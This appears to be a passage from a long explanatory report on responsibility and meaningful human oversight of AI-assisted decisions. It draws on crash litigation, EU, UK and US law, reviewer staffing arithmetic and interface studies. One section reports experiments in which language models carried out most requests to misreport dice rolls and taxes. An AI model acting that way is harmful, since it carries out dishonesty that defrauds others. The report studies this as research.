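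Within days of the crash, the city's police chief said that Uber "would likely not be at fault", as Elish records. The company settled with members of Herzberg's family and faced no charges. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation in 2023.

The British Act might not have helped her. A test car that needs someone to watch the road is not an authorised automated vehicle, so its safety driver would still be the driver. The Act therefore gives test drivers much less protection than it gives users of finished vehicles.

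### Key Largo, 2019

The driver in the Florida case was also not watching the road. George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires constant attention, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. His Model S crossed an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

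In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible and the driver, McGee, 67%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. A jury can evidently hold a driver mainly responsible and still punish the manufacturer severely. Tesla has blamed McGee's negligence rather than any defect, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

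Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that trial judge Beth Bloom refused in February to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the case is listed as pending in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber and other business groups want the court to throw out the verdict. So do the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court won't do that, they want it to cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, which would be about $128 million if only Tesla's share of those damages is counted.

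Both cases involved a distracted driver and a system that could have done more to prevent the crash, but the outcomes for the companies were very different. One reason is that Arizona prosecutors were considering criminal charges, while the Florida jury could divide fault in a civil case. Neither process gave the driver or the company any idea beforehand of its share of the responsibility.

### Moving responsibility up the chain

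California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether somebody else was partly at fault. The law weakens the practical effect of Matthias's dilemma, but a company can revive much of the same argument by saying that the system's behaviour was unforeseeable. The law also doesn't settle whether the maker or the user is responsible, so a provider can still blame the officer.

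The EU's revised Product Liability Directive focuses more on makers. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay if a defect kills or injures someone or damages their property or data, even if the manufacturer was not careless. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as its manufacturer.

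The directive also helps people who can't examine how a product works. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. The court can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult, provided the injured person shows that a defect is likely. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so it probably wouldn't help a claimant who lost his housing support or a job applicant rejected by a biased system.

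Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a deployer takes on a provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the benefits agency used a general-purpose chatbot to score claims, for example, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to test and document it. This is reasonable in one respect, because the agency's choice created the risk, but the agency may know very little about how the chatbot works.

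The original provider must then share information and give technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the agency with all the duties but without a right to the information it needs to perform them. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

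Australia may go further by making it a crime to fail to prevent harm caused by AI. The proposed offence could apply even when nobody intended the harm (Taylor, 2026, *Humans or robots?*). Avinash Singh, a criminal lawyer, doubts that criminal law is well suited to behaviour that companies may be unable to predict. The offence's effect would depend heavily on which precautions counted as a defence.

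### Who holds the logs

A legal duty to explain a decision is of limited use when the organisation can't find out what happened. Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, describe this as a common problem. When a company connects its software to an outside AI service, it often records what it sent and what came back, but it may not record the model version, the retrieved documents, the settings and thresholds, or any later processing that changed the result. If the provider updates the matching rule in the two months before the benefits agency discovers its mistake, nobody at the agency can work out why the model refused the claim.

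The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. But many of the useful logs are on a provider's servers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act has a related weakness. A user-in-charge who relies on her immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time, and usually that no transition period had run out. Her best evidence is the car's data, which the manufacturer may hold. Regulations can require the self-driving entity to share data, and the Act mentions public authorities and businesses such as insurers as recipients, but not the user.

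The Florida case shows how much can depend on such data. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that the car had sent crash data to Tesla within minutes, but Tesla told the victims' lawyers it did not have the data. An expert working for the victims later recovered a copy from the car's computer, but most people harmed by a machine can't afford such an expert. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data.

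Contracts have to fill much of this gap, and the deployer has the most bargaining power before it signs. The agency should require the provider to:

- record, for each decision, the model version, the data used, the threshold and the exact recommendation the officer saw
- give notice before changing anything that could alter decisions, and keep the old version available for re-running disputed cases
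- keep records for as long as a claimant can appeal or sue, and stop routine deletion when somebody complains
- hand over records within a fixed number of days, even after the contract ends or if the provider goes out of business

A small agency may not get these terms from a large provider. It can then store more data itself, or decide that the product is unsuitable for refusing people's claims. Keeping more records creates a privacy risk because they will contain wages, addresses and perhaps medical details, so the contract should limit who can read them.

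Records that cover only the operator can make scapegoating easier. In Tempe, a camera inside the car filmed Vasquez glancing down, and television stations repeated the footage for days. There was no comparable footage of Uber's engineers deciding to disable the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. A log of how fast the benefits officer clicked "refuse" would also be one-sided without a record of who set her caseload and what the screen showed her.

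### Who pays and who answers

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which is in force (Simmons & Simmons, *Liability to Licensing*, 2026), the insurer pays the victim when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The victim is paid before anyone settles who was at fault, and the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. This helps an injured cyclist, who doesn't have to sue a software company. But the insurer may know nothing about why the car failed to stop, and its payment doesn't oblige anyone to find out.

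Making companies pay for harm can encourage them to build safer systems, and may influence whether doctors and other professionals follow a machine's advice. This incentive is weakest when harms are small and widely spread, as with the $350 blood test that Cigna refused to pay for, because few people will sue over that amount. A large company may also treat settlements as an ordinary cost. Settlements often include confidentiality terms, which can leave the public and other deployers unaware of the fault.

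A claimant who is paid in full still has nobody to question. The British Act lets the government summon a company's staff to answer questions, but it gives bereaved families no such power. A deployer can partly fix this by requiring the provider, in its contract, to name an engineer who will explain a disputed result to the agency within, say, ten working days. The head of housing support could then pass the explanation on to the claimant and answer for having chosen that provider.

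## Giving reviewers the power to refuse

With a good contract, the benefits agency can get the provider's logs and an engineer's explanation of a wrongful refusal. But the officer who signs the next refusal still needs to be able to stop it. What she needs to stop it depends on why the agency wants a person involved, and agencies often don't say why.

### What the reviewer is for

The American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe nine roles for a person working alongside an algorithm. The person may correct mistakes, take over when the system fails, give reasons for the outcome, or protect the dignity of the people affected. The person may also bear liability, show that a human took part, slow the process down, preserve a human job, or help people use the system.

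An officer whose job is to correct mistakes needs evidence the model didn't use or may have misread, such as the claimant's payslips. She also needs the power to change the result, and it helps if she later learns which of her decisions were wrong. An officer whose job is to give reasons needs to understand the rule well enough to explain why it applies to this claimant, and she must be able to hold back any refusal she can't explain. Herbert, the executive in the hiring example, could have corrected mistakes but couldn't have given reasons.

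A reviewer who is there to absorb blame doesn't need any power over the decision. No agency would put that role in a job description, so it helps to look at what an officer's powers let her do. If she can't see the payslips or overrule the score, she can do little more than take the blame and prove that a human took part.

The roles can also conflict. If an agency adds a reviewer to slow down evictions, she defeats that purpose by working efficiently. An officer who checks only wage records may correct many errors without any claimant feeling that someone considered his situation.

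### Four conditions for real review

Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can oversee an AI system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarise these as causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. On this account, an expert with no authority can't oversee the system effectively, and neither can a manager with full authority who hasn't seen the file.

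*Causal power* is the ability to step in and reduce a risk. The officer needs written authority to reject a recommendation, and her rejection has to take effect before the payments stop. She should also be able to suspend similar cases when she sees the same fault several times in a morning. Disagreeing must not take her much longer than agreeing, because the agency would then be making agreement the easier choice.

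*Epistemic access* means knowing enough to recognise the risk and deal with it. The officer needs to see the original documents as well as the score, and to know how the model tends to fail. An hour studying twenty past mistakes, including a few cases of mistaken identity, would help her more than a day's training on "AI awareness". A literature review by the French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), identifies opaque outputs and users' excessive trust in the system as two key obstacles to oversight. Training can help reduce excessive trust, but if nobody can explain a score, the officer needs enough other evidence to decide without it.

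*Self-control* means being in charge of one's own conduct, which a tired or drunk reviewer isn't. The agency is partly responsible for a reviewer's self-control, because it sets her caseload and breaks. It should cap her cases per day and let her stop when she can no longer concentrate, even if the queue is long.

*Fitting intentions* means being motivated to do the job properly. Cigna's monthly scorecards worked against this by tracking speed. An agency should not count overrides against an officer at her appraisal, and she needs someone outside her line of management to go to if her manager does. But the agency should protect an override only if the officer records a reason for it, because an officer who rejects the model's advice just for claimants she likes should have to answer for it.

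These four conditions overlap with the coherent sphere of responsibility, which also requires knowledge and power. They add the reviewer's state of mind but leave out whether she has to answer to anyone, so an officer could meet all four and still never hear from the claimant. They also describe a reviewer who can catch errors, but whether she does has to be tested.

### What the law asks of a reviewer

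Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

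Together the articles cover causal power and epistemic access quite well, but they set no minimum time for a review and don't protect a reviewer who often disagrees. "Necessary support" might include a minimum time and such protection, but a deployer could also take it to mean just a helpdesk. The duties now start in December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, which include deciding who gets public benefits, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

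UK data protection law instead applies different rules depending on whether human involvement is meaningful. The ICO's draft guidance gives the example of an employer that uses software to score job applicants. The employer can call the process meaningfully human only if people review every candidate, not just the high scorers. Having managers or psychologists help design the model isn't enough. The care the benefits agency took in setting the refusal threshold therefore wouldn't count as meaningful human involvement.

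In 2019 the ICO already expected reviewers to have the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation. It also wanted them to be confident that they wouldn't be penalised for doing so, according to the law blog Data Protection Report (2019). If reviewers routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output, their decisions might count as solely automated.

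Employers still seem to get this wrong. An article from Chambers reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who automate recruitment "are likely relying on solely automated decisions". We can't estimate a national rate from 30 employers, but the finding suggests that organisations are poor at judging their own review processes.

The new guidance went out for consultation in March 2026 and appears to have still been a draft in mid-November. The Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026), and six weeks later its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its products on automated decisions as "forthcoming". The regulator must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the law firm Burges Salmon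 (2026) expected before the end of the year. It was still collecting evidence on AI agents for that code until 20 November, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026). An agency buying a system now can use the draft guidance to understand the regulator's thinking, but shouldn't treat it as settled.

Samiul Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the safeguards for automated decisions, such as the rights to human intervention and to contest the result, don't extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement. Under the UK test, then, if the benefits officer starts reviewing files properly, the claimant loses those rights, even though the model may still have shaped the officer's decision. The claimant keeps any ordinary right of appeal, and the agency can, and probably should, offer the same safeguards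 voluntarily.

Samiul Huq proposes filling the gap with an older rule. In 1976 the House of Lords considered an education secretary's order that Tameside council go ahead with replacing its grammar schools. The secretary doubted that the council could select pupils for those schools in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but he hadn't established whether it could do so without their help. Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, those steps should include finding out whether the system is suitable and reliable.

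This would put the burden of inquiry on the public authority, which can test a model on thousands of claims, while the officer sees one file at a time. The weakness is that courts step in only when no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with its inquiries. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, questions whether that standard is strict enough for AI. Samiul Huq thinks it is, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more irrational it is for the authority not to know how well the system works.

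The European Data Protection Supervisor uses a more demanding definition, under which oversight is meaningful when someone's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions (EDPS, 2025). A conscientious officer who reads every file but makes the results slightly worse would fail this test, though she might well pass a test of only her authority and effort. This definition is fairer to claimants, but to know whether it meets it, an agency has to measure what its reviewers change.

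In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, Britain's parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights says the "mere presence" of a person in the loop is not enough (quoted in Crick, 2026). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

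The Joint Committee on Human Rights also complains that technology companies can pass liability to deployers too freely, and argues that responsibility for preventing harm should belong to whoever is best able to prevent it. These recommendations are not law. The government had two months to reply, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights on human rights and AI* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments.

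### How many reviewers it takes

None of these legal tests specifies how many people an agency must employ, but an agency can use simple arithmetic to work out when review must be nominal. Suppose a larger agency's model produces 1,000 cases a day, each needing a signature, and the agency has one reviewer with 420 working minutes after breaks. The reviewer would have about 25 seconds per case, only enough to read the recommendation and sign.

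If reviewing a case properly takes six minutes, a reviewer can handle 70 cases a day, so the agency needs 15 reviewers. Six minutes isn't generous, since the benefits officer with 40 claims a day has more than ten minutes for each. Fifteen reviewers would also have almost no spare time. If one case in 20 takes an extra 20 minutes because the reviewer disagrees with the model, the agency needs 17. If holidays, illness and training also take up 15% of working days, it needs 20.

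The article on human review in Tech Policy Press argues that an agency with enough people to review decisions faithfully would not need to automate them. Matthias made much the same point about cancer diagnosis. The argument is too strong where checking is much quicker than deciding. In the earlier example, ten officers working without the model each cleared a claim every 42 minutes, or 100 a day between them. At that rate, 1,000 claims a day would take 100 officers, so an agency with 20 careful reviewers would still save most of the work. The argument is much stronger for discretionary decisions such as the last hardship grant, where a reviewer has to weigh the claims afresh and saves very little time.

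Now suppose the budget allows two reviewers. They have 840 minutes a day between them, and the agency can spend that time in several ways:

| What the agency does | Cases a person reviews each day | Time per case | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a signature on everything | 1,000 | 50 seconds | Nothing is left over, but the review is nominal |
| Reviews properly and lets the others wait | 140 | 6 minutes | The queue grows by 860 a day |
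| Reviews proposed refusals and lets software approve the others | 140 at most | 6 minutes | Nobody sees the wrong approvals |
| Reviews a sample | 140 | 6 minutes | Software alone decides 860 |

The first arrangement is the worst, because two people would be blamed for a thousand decisions they couldn't examine. Letting the queue grow is more honest, but it hurts claimants waiting for rent money. Reviewing only refusals is probably the best choice for benefits, since a wrongful refusal can make someone lose their home. This works only if the model proposes no more than 140 refusals a day.

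If the model proposes 300, the agency needs five reviewers. With only two, it could send them the 140 weakest claims and pay the other 160. If a quarter of those 160 were ineligible, the agency would make 40 wrong payments a day, and the head of housing support could compare their cost with the salaries of three more reviewers. That choice is hers, and the reviewers shouldn't have to make it tacitly by reading faster.

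Sampling is defensible if the agency admits that software decides the remaining cases. In the UK, it would then have to give those claimants the safeguards for automated decisions, which also take staff time. Suppose software refuses 300 people a day and 5% contest the result, the share Cigna expected to appeal. At half an hour each, those 15 cases would use more than half of the two reviewers' day. The agency may also be able to reduce the need for review by fixing the model. For example, matching wage records by date of birth as well as name would prevent many cases of mistaken identity.

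If reviewers still couldn't do the work after these changes, the agency shouldn't launch the system. Mistakes in the old process are a good reason to compare it with the new one, but they don't justify telling claimants that a person reviewed their case.

### Green's objection

More staff may not be enough. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some preserved officials' discretion to overrule an algorithm, and others demanded that human involvement be meaningful. Green argues that all of them depend on people judging when an algorithm is wrong and correcting only those cases, which research suggests people can't do reliably.

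His other complaint is that requiring a reviewer can help an agency adopt a flawed model it should have rejected, because the agency can answer every worry about the model by pointing to the officer who checks it. The officer also becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame when the model fails. On this view, better training for the benefits officer might even do harm, by making a bad system look respectable.

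Green would therefore move the main check from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for the decision in question and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only with approval. The benefits agency would have to show before launch that officers notice when the wages belong to somebody else, given six minutes and a file.

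This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but it has problems. Small agencies may not be able to run such experiments, and officers who know they are taking part in one may be unusually careful. Public approval can also rest on bad information, and Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt on the basis of a misleading proposal. Voters may also care little about wrongful refusals if they dislike the claimants. Institutional approval can stop an agency from launching a hopeless system, but someone still has to notice the individual errors that get through, such as a wage record that belongs to a stranger.

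In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux also starts from the fallibility of reviewers, but keeps a larger role for them. He calls people's involvement *constitutive* if the decision can't happen without them, and *corrective* if they can change a decision that would otherwise go ahead. The officer whose signature completes every refusal has a constitutive role. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues explain in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) that Laux, in later work with Kevin Baum, treats a person who must approve every output as a gate in the process. If that person approves as a matter of routine, they provide no oversight.

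Laux suggests guarding against bad overseers the way democracies guard against bad officials. Overseers should have to justify their decisions and hold the role for limited periods, important decisions should involve more than one person, and courts and the public should be able to examine what overseers did. For the agency, this could mean rotating officers, giving disputed refusals a second reader and publishing how often each type of recommendation gets overturned.

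Having two reviewers read every case, at six minutes each, would raise the minimum from 15 reviewers to 29, so the agency would have to save second readers for the most serious refusals. The two readers are also less independent than they look if both see the same score before opening the file. Even so, Laux's proposals fit the evidence about human weakness better than a rule that simply requires one officer to be vigilant.

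### Work that people can keep doing

An arrangement that works in its first month can fail later because the reviewers get bored. In the 2025 workshops, Faas and colleagues asked twelve people with grading experience in computer science or psychology to oversee an AI system that had marked students' tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, about 15 seconds per answer.

Most of them started by marking every answer again and comparing the result with the AI's. They soon found this impossible, and many felt frustrated or useless. They then began to choose which answers to check. Some checked answers with full marks or none, where they expected the AI to do worst, and others looked for students who might fail because of a mistake. A few picked whatever was easiest or most fun.

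Overloaded reviewers chose for themselves which cases to check, and their choices were not morally equal. One participant who focused on full marks felt bad about only taking points away. Another tried to stop students from failing unfairly and had a better experience. In the benefits office, an officer who looked mainly for wrongful approvals would find only reasons to take money away from people. The agency should therefore decide which cases come first, rather than leave that to tired officers.

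The 2026 study followed eight tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant for a university statistics course. The assistant had 2,493 conversations with students. Each tutor had to review at least five a week, a minimum that would cover about a fifth of the total. The tutors found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom in how they did it, but they called the task boring, tedious and "like a chore".

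The tutors' biggest complaint was that they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. For most of the study the comments didn't, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them affect students. In week nine the researchers used the comments once to revise the assistant's instructions, and added several features, including a way to choose which conversations to review and a page for sharing odd ones with colleagues. The tutors liked both, but still doubted that their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't make up for a missing link between what overseers report and what the system does.

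Eight students who used the new interface for about three weeks can't show what will happen to benefits officers after three years. The students were also overseeing a study aid, where a bad answer does far less harm than losing a home. But the problem seems likely to recur wherever reviewers send corrections into a system and hear nothing back. An agency could reply to every override within a week, telling the officer whether she was right and whether anyone had fixed the cause.

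Some of the tutors enjoyed the task because they learned from the assistant's answers. The researchers are wary of encouraging this, because a reviewer who learns the subject from the system may lose the independent judgement needed to criticise it. A new benefits officer trained mostly on the model's past decisions would have the same problem. She should spend her first weeks deciding claims without the model, and regularly do so again afterwards.

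The tutors also disagreed about what a good answer was. One realised they had marked something as a fault in one conversation and its opposite as a fault in another. The tutors asked for a common standard, partly to be fair to the students. Faas and colleagues argue that someone in authority has to set that standard and take responsibility for it, because otherwise the choice falls to whichever reviewer opens the file. If one officer refuses a claim over a missing payslip and another phones the employer, more training in how the model works won't settle who is right, so the head of housing support has to decide and tell them both.

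## Designing screens that keep the moral stakes in view

Even an officer with enough time, authority and a clear standard sees the claimant only on a screen. Her screen shows the word "refuse" and a confidence figure, but nothing about the flat he could lose. Mary Cummings, then an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that such a design can create a *moral buffer*, a psychological distance that lets people separate themselves morally from their actions. She was thinking mainly of weapons and medical software, but her argument covers any software that can harm people.

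### Where the distance comes from

Part of the distance is physical. A soldier can redirect a missile from over 1,000 miles away and never see whom it hits. Cummings compares this with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the person and only 35% when they couldn't. (The 70% comes from a version in which volunteers also had to press the person's hand onto a metal plate. When the two were merely in the same room, 60% refused to go on to the end.)

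An officer who works a street away from the claimant can be just as detached, because software creates distance in other ways. When a system does a lot on its own and gives little feedback, people start to treat it as an independent agent. Pilots, for example, ask "What is it doing?" about their own autopilots. People who each handle a small part of the work can easily forget what the whole is for. They also come to treat a system's recommendations as authoritative when those are usually right. Cummings's example is APACHE, a scoring system that hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant staff only to consult it, but overworked staff could come to treat the score as the decision, and then say that the computer had turned off the life support. Cummings also objects to the tone of a military planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog.

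A moral buffer is different from missing information. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. The crew thought the plane was descending towards them when it was climbing, because their display didn't show how fast its altitude was changing. They needed to see that number, and a stronger sense of what was at stake wouldn't have supplied it. The benefits screen has both faults, since it leaves out the payslips as well as the flat. If the agency fixed only the moral buffer, the officer might feel terrible about refusing the man but still do it, because the payslips would still be missing.

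Cummings had little direct evidence for the buffer, and nobody measured whether the dog made planners careless. She cites interviews in which 29 computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for errors, but their answers may reflect how people talk more than how they act. Better experiments came almost twenty years later.

### Asking a machine to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that gave people a chance to cheat and varied how they could hand the task to a machine. In the first two studies, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent per point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents, and someone who reported a 6 every time could earn 60.

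The first study randomly assigned 597 people to four ways of reporting. The second study, with 801 people, also let those with a machine report the rolls themselves instead. About half chose to delegate, whichever interface they had, and the second study's figures for delegation cover only that half. The results of the two studies were very similar:

| Way of reporting | What the person had to do | Share who were honest |
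|---|---|---|
| In person | Report each roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Say what the machine should report for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Training data | Pick an example dataset with honest reports, some inflated ones or all sixes | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a seven-notch dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability. Most people don't want to seem dishonest, to themselves or to others. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" has spelled out a lie, whereas turning a dial towards profit gets much the same result without stating the lie, and lets the person believe that the machine worked out the details.

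This explanation fits the pattern, but the interfaces differed in other ways too. The researchers hadn't expected honesty to fall from 95% to 75% with explicit rules, which leave hardly any room for denial. Perhaps writing one dishonest rule is easier than telling ten separate lies. The figure for the dial also depends on the scoring, which counted only one of the seven notches as honest, so someone choosing at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. The main results held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead, so the effect is probably real, but its size is less certain.

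People now mostly instruct machines in ordinary language, which can be as vague as a dial setting. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for a machine. They classified a quarter of their own instructions as requests to cheat, about the same share as with explicit rules, although outside raters put the share at 40%. There was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a fourth study, participants had to declare their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents 85.0%, a small difference that could add up across a whole tax system.

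Human and AI agents differed much more in whether they obeyed. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though they earned money by following instructions. The language models carried out about 95% of these requests in the dice task and 60% in the tax task. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced them, so the rates may be different now. Adding a blunt ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instruction was the most effective remedy. A general reminder about fairness and integrity helped much less for most of the models.

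For an organisation, this means that delegating to software can remove a person who might have said no, and that users should have to state what they are asking for. Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that make it easy for users to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret an instruction. They also recommend always giving people the option of doing the task themselves. In the last two studies, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do so in future.

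Suppose the head of housing support sets the refusal threshold with a slider that runs from "accuracy" to "savings". The agency could replace the slider with a statement that she has to confirm: "Recommend refusal when recorded wages exceed the limit, without checking dates of birth. Expected wrongful refusals: 12 a month." She could still choose that setting, but she couldn't say later that she had only asked for savings. The effect on her choice may be smaller than in the experiments, because she doesn't keep the money saved. But the claimant would at least know which instruction to ask her about.

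### Leaving the overseer a real choice

Unlike a slider, which lets its user be too vague, a reviewer's screen may leave her no choice at all. *Don't blame me* reports an experiment in which 274 people watched ten short videos from a self-flying delivery drone. Each time something went wrong, such as a change in the weather, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, so that each participant could select from six, four, two or just one. The AI always left the right action available in the first nine videos, but in the tenth every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

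People with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else, but having two options rather than six made no significant difference. Accuracy rose only with a single option. This is unsurprising because the one available button was the right one, so the score mostly measured the simulated AI's accuracy. It is more surprising that cutting the options from six to two didn't detectably improve accuracy.

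The safest screen in the experiment also gave people the least reason to feel responsible. People who had a real choice took part in the decision but crashed more drones. When people felt less responsible, the responsibility didn't clearly shift to anyone else, since ratings of the AI's developer stayed much the same.

A designer could easily hide this problem by offering two buttons, one of them absurd. The researchers call this a pseudo-choice and argue that it shouldn't satisfy legal requirements for human oversight. Their own screen included something like one. Participants could reject every action, but that couldn't save the drone, and they did so in under 2% of decisions. A designer should first find out whether people catch errors that the AI misses. If they don't, it is more honest to automate the decision and name someone who answers for automating it. If people do catch such errors,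 the screen should let the reviewer choose an action that the AI has ruled out, perhaps after recording a reason.

Feeling responsible is weak evidence of being responsible. Nobody could have prevented the tenth crash, but people who had six buttons felt more responsible for it than people who had one. Their feelings seem to have followed the appearance of choice, not control over the outcome. Participants also held the AI as responsible as its developer, which most philosophers would call a mistake. They were mostly inexperienced, and the drone crashes weren't real. The benefits agency therefore can't show that its officers are responsible by asking them whether they feel responsible.

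### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Seeing a machine's answer first can strongly influence experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experimenters first built trust with ten correct suggestions, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the figures don't measure how often a real system would mislead radiologists. Time pressure may increase the AI's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, participants gave the AI's advice about as much weight as their own first judgement, and more when they had to hurry.

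An obvious remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's answers. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and the other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first.

The screen put a red triangle next to a finding when the AI's confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start said "yes" to 20% of findings just below that threshold and 48% of findings just above it. The AI's confidence was nearly the same for findings just above and just below the threshold, so the triangle probably caused most of the jump. Among radiologists who decided first, before seeing the AI's answers, the share rose only from 25% to 40%.

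Deciding first reduced the AI's influence whether the AI was right or wrong. On findings where experts usually agree, radiologists who decided first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, those who decided first were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. Taken at face value, these figures imply that deciding first improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than a third of cases. But with so few participants, any of these differences could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who decided first, 91% for the others and 94% for the AI alone.

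Radiologists who decided first also revised only 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI initially disagreed, and they were less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion in those cases. This is a drawback, because a second look is most useful when there is a disagreement. Deciding first didn't measurably lengthen the task, but the radiologists' speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a difference.

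Earlier studies with members of the public had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues report that in one, deciding before seeing the AI's advice slightly improved predictions, while another detected no difference in anchoring or performance.

Reviewers may also defer to the AI more when they are less confident. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident and 36% of the time when they were most confident. The analysis was unplanned and covered only 27 people. An agency could still ask officers to record their confidence and, when a confident officer disagrees with the AI, send the case to a second reader instead of expecting the officer to back down.

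For answerability, the best argument for having an officer decide before she sees the model's recommendation is that she will have reasons of her own to give the claimant, not that she will be more accurate. She will have read the payslips and formed a view. If she then follows the model, she can say what changed her mind, whereas Herbert, the executive who trusted the hiring system, could say only that he had followed it.

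Organisations may adopt the practice for the less admirable reason that it could reduce their legal risk. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports an experiment with 282 mock jurors. They read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. The mistake and the injury were the same in every case, but about 75% of the jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care after reading the scan once, with the AI's answer. Only 53% thought so when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the answer.

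Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2026) that double reading takes longer but should reduce legal liability. A hospital could therefore gain legal protection from a second reading even if its doctors almost never change their minds.

### Pauses and questions

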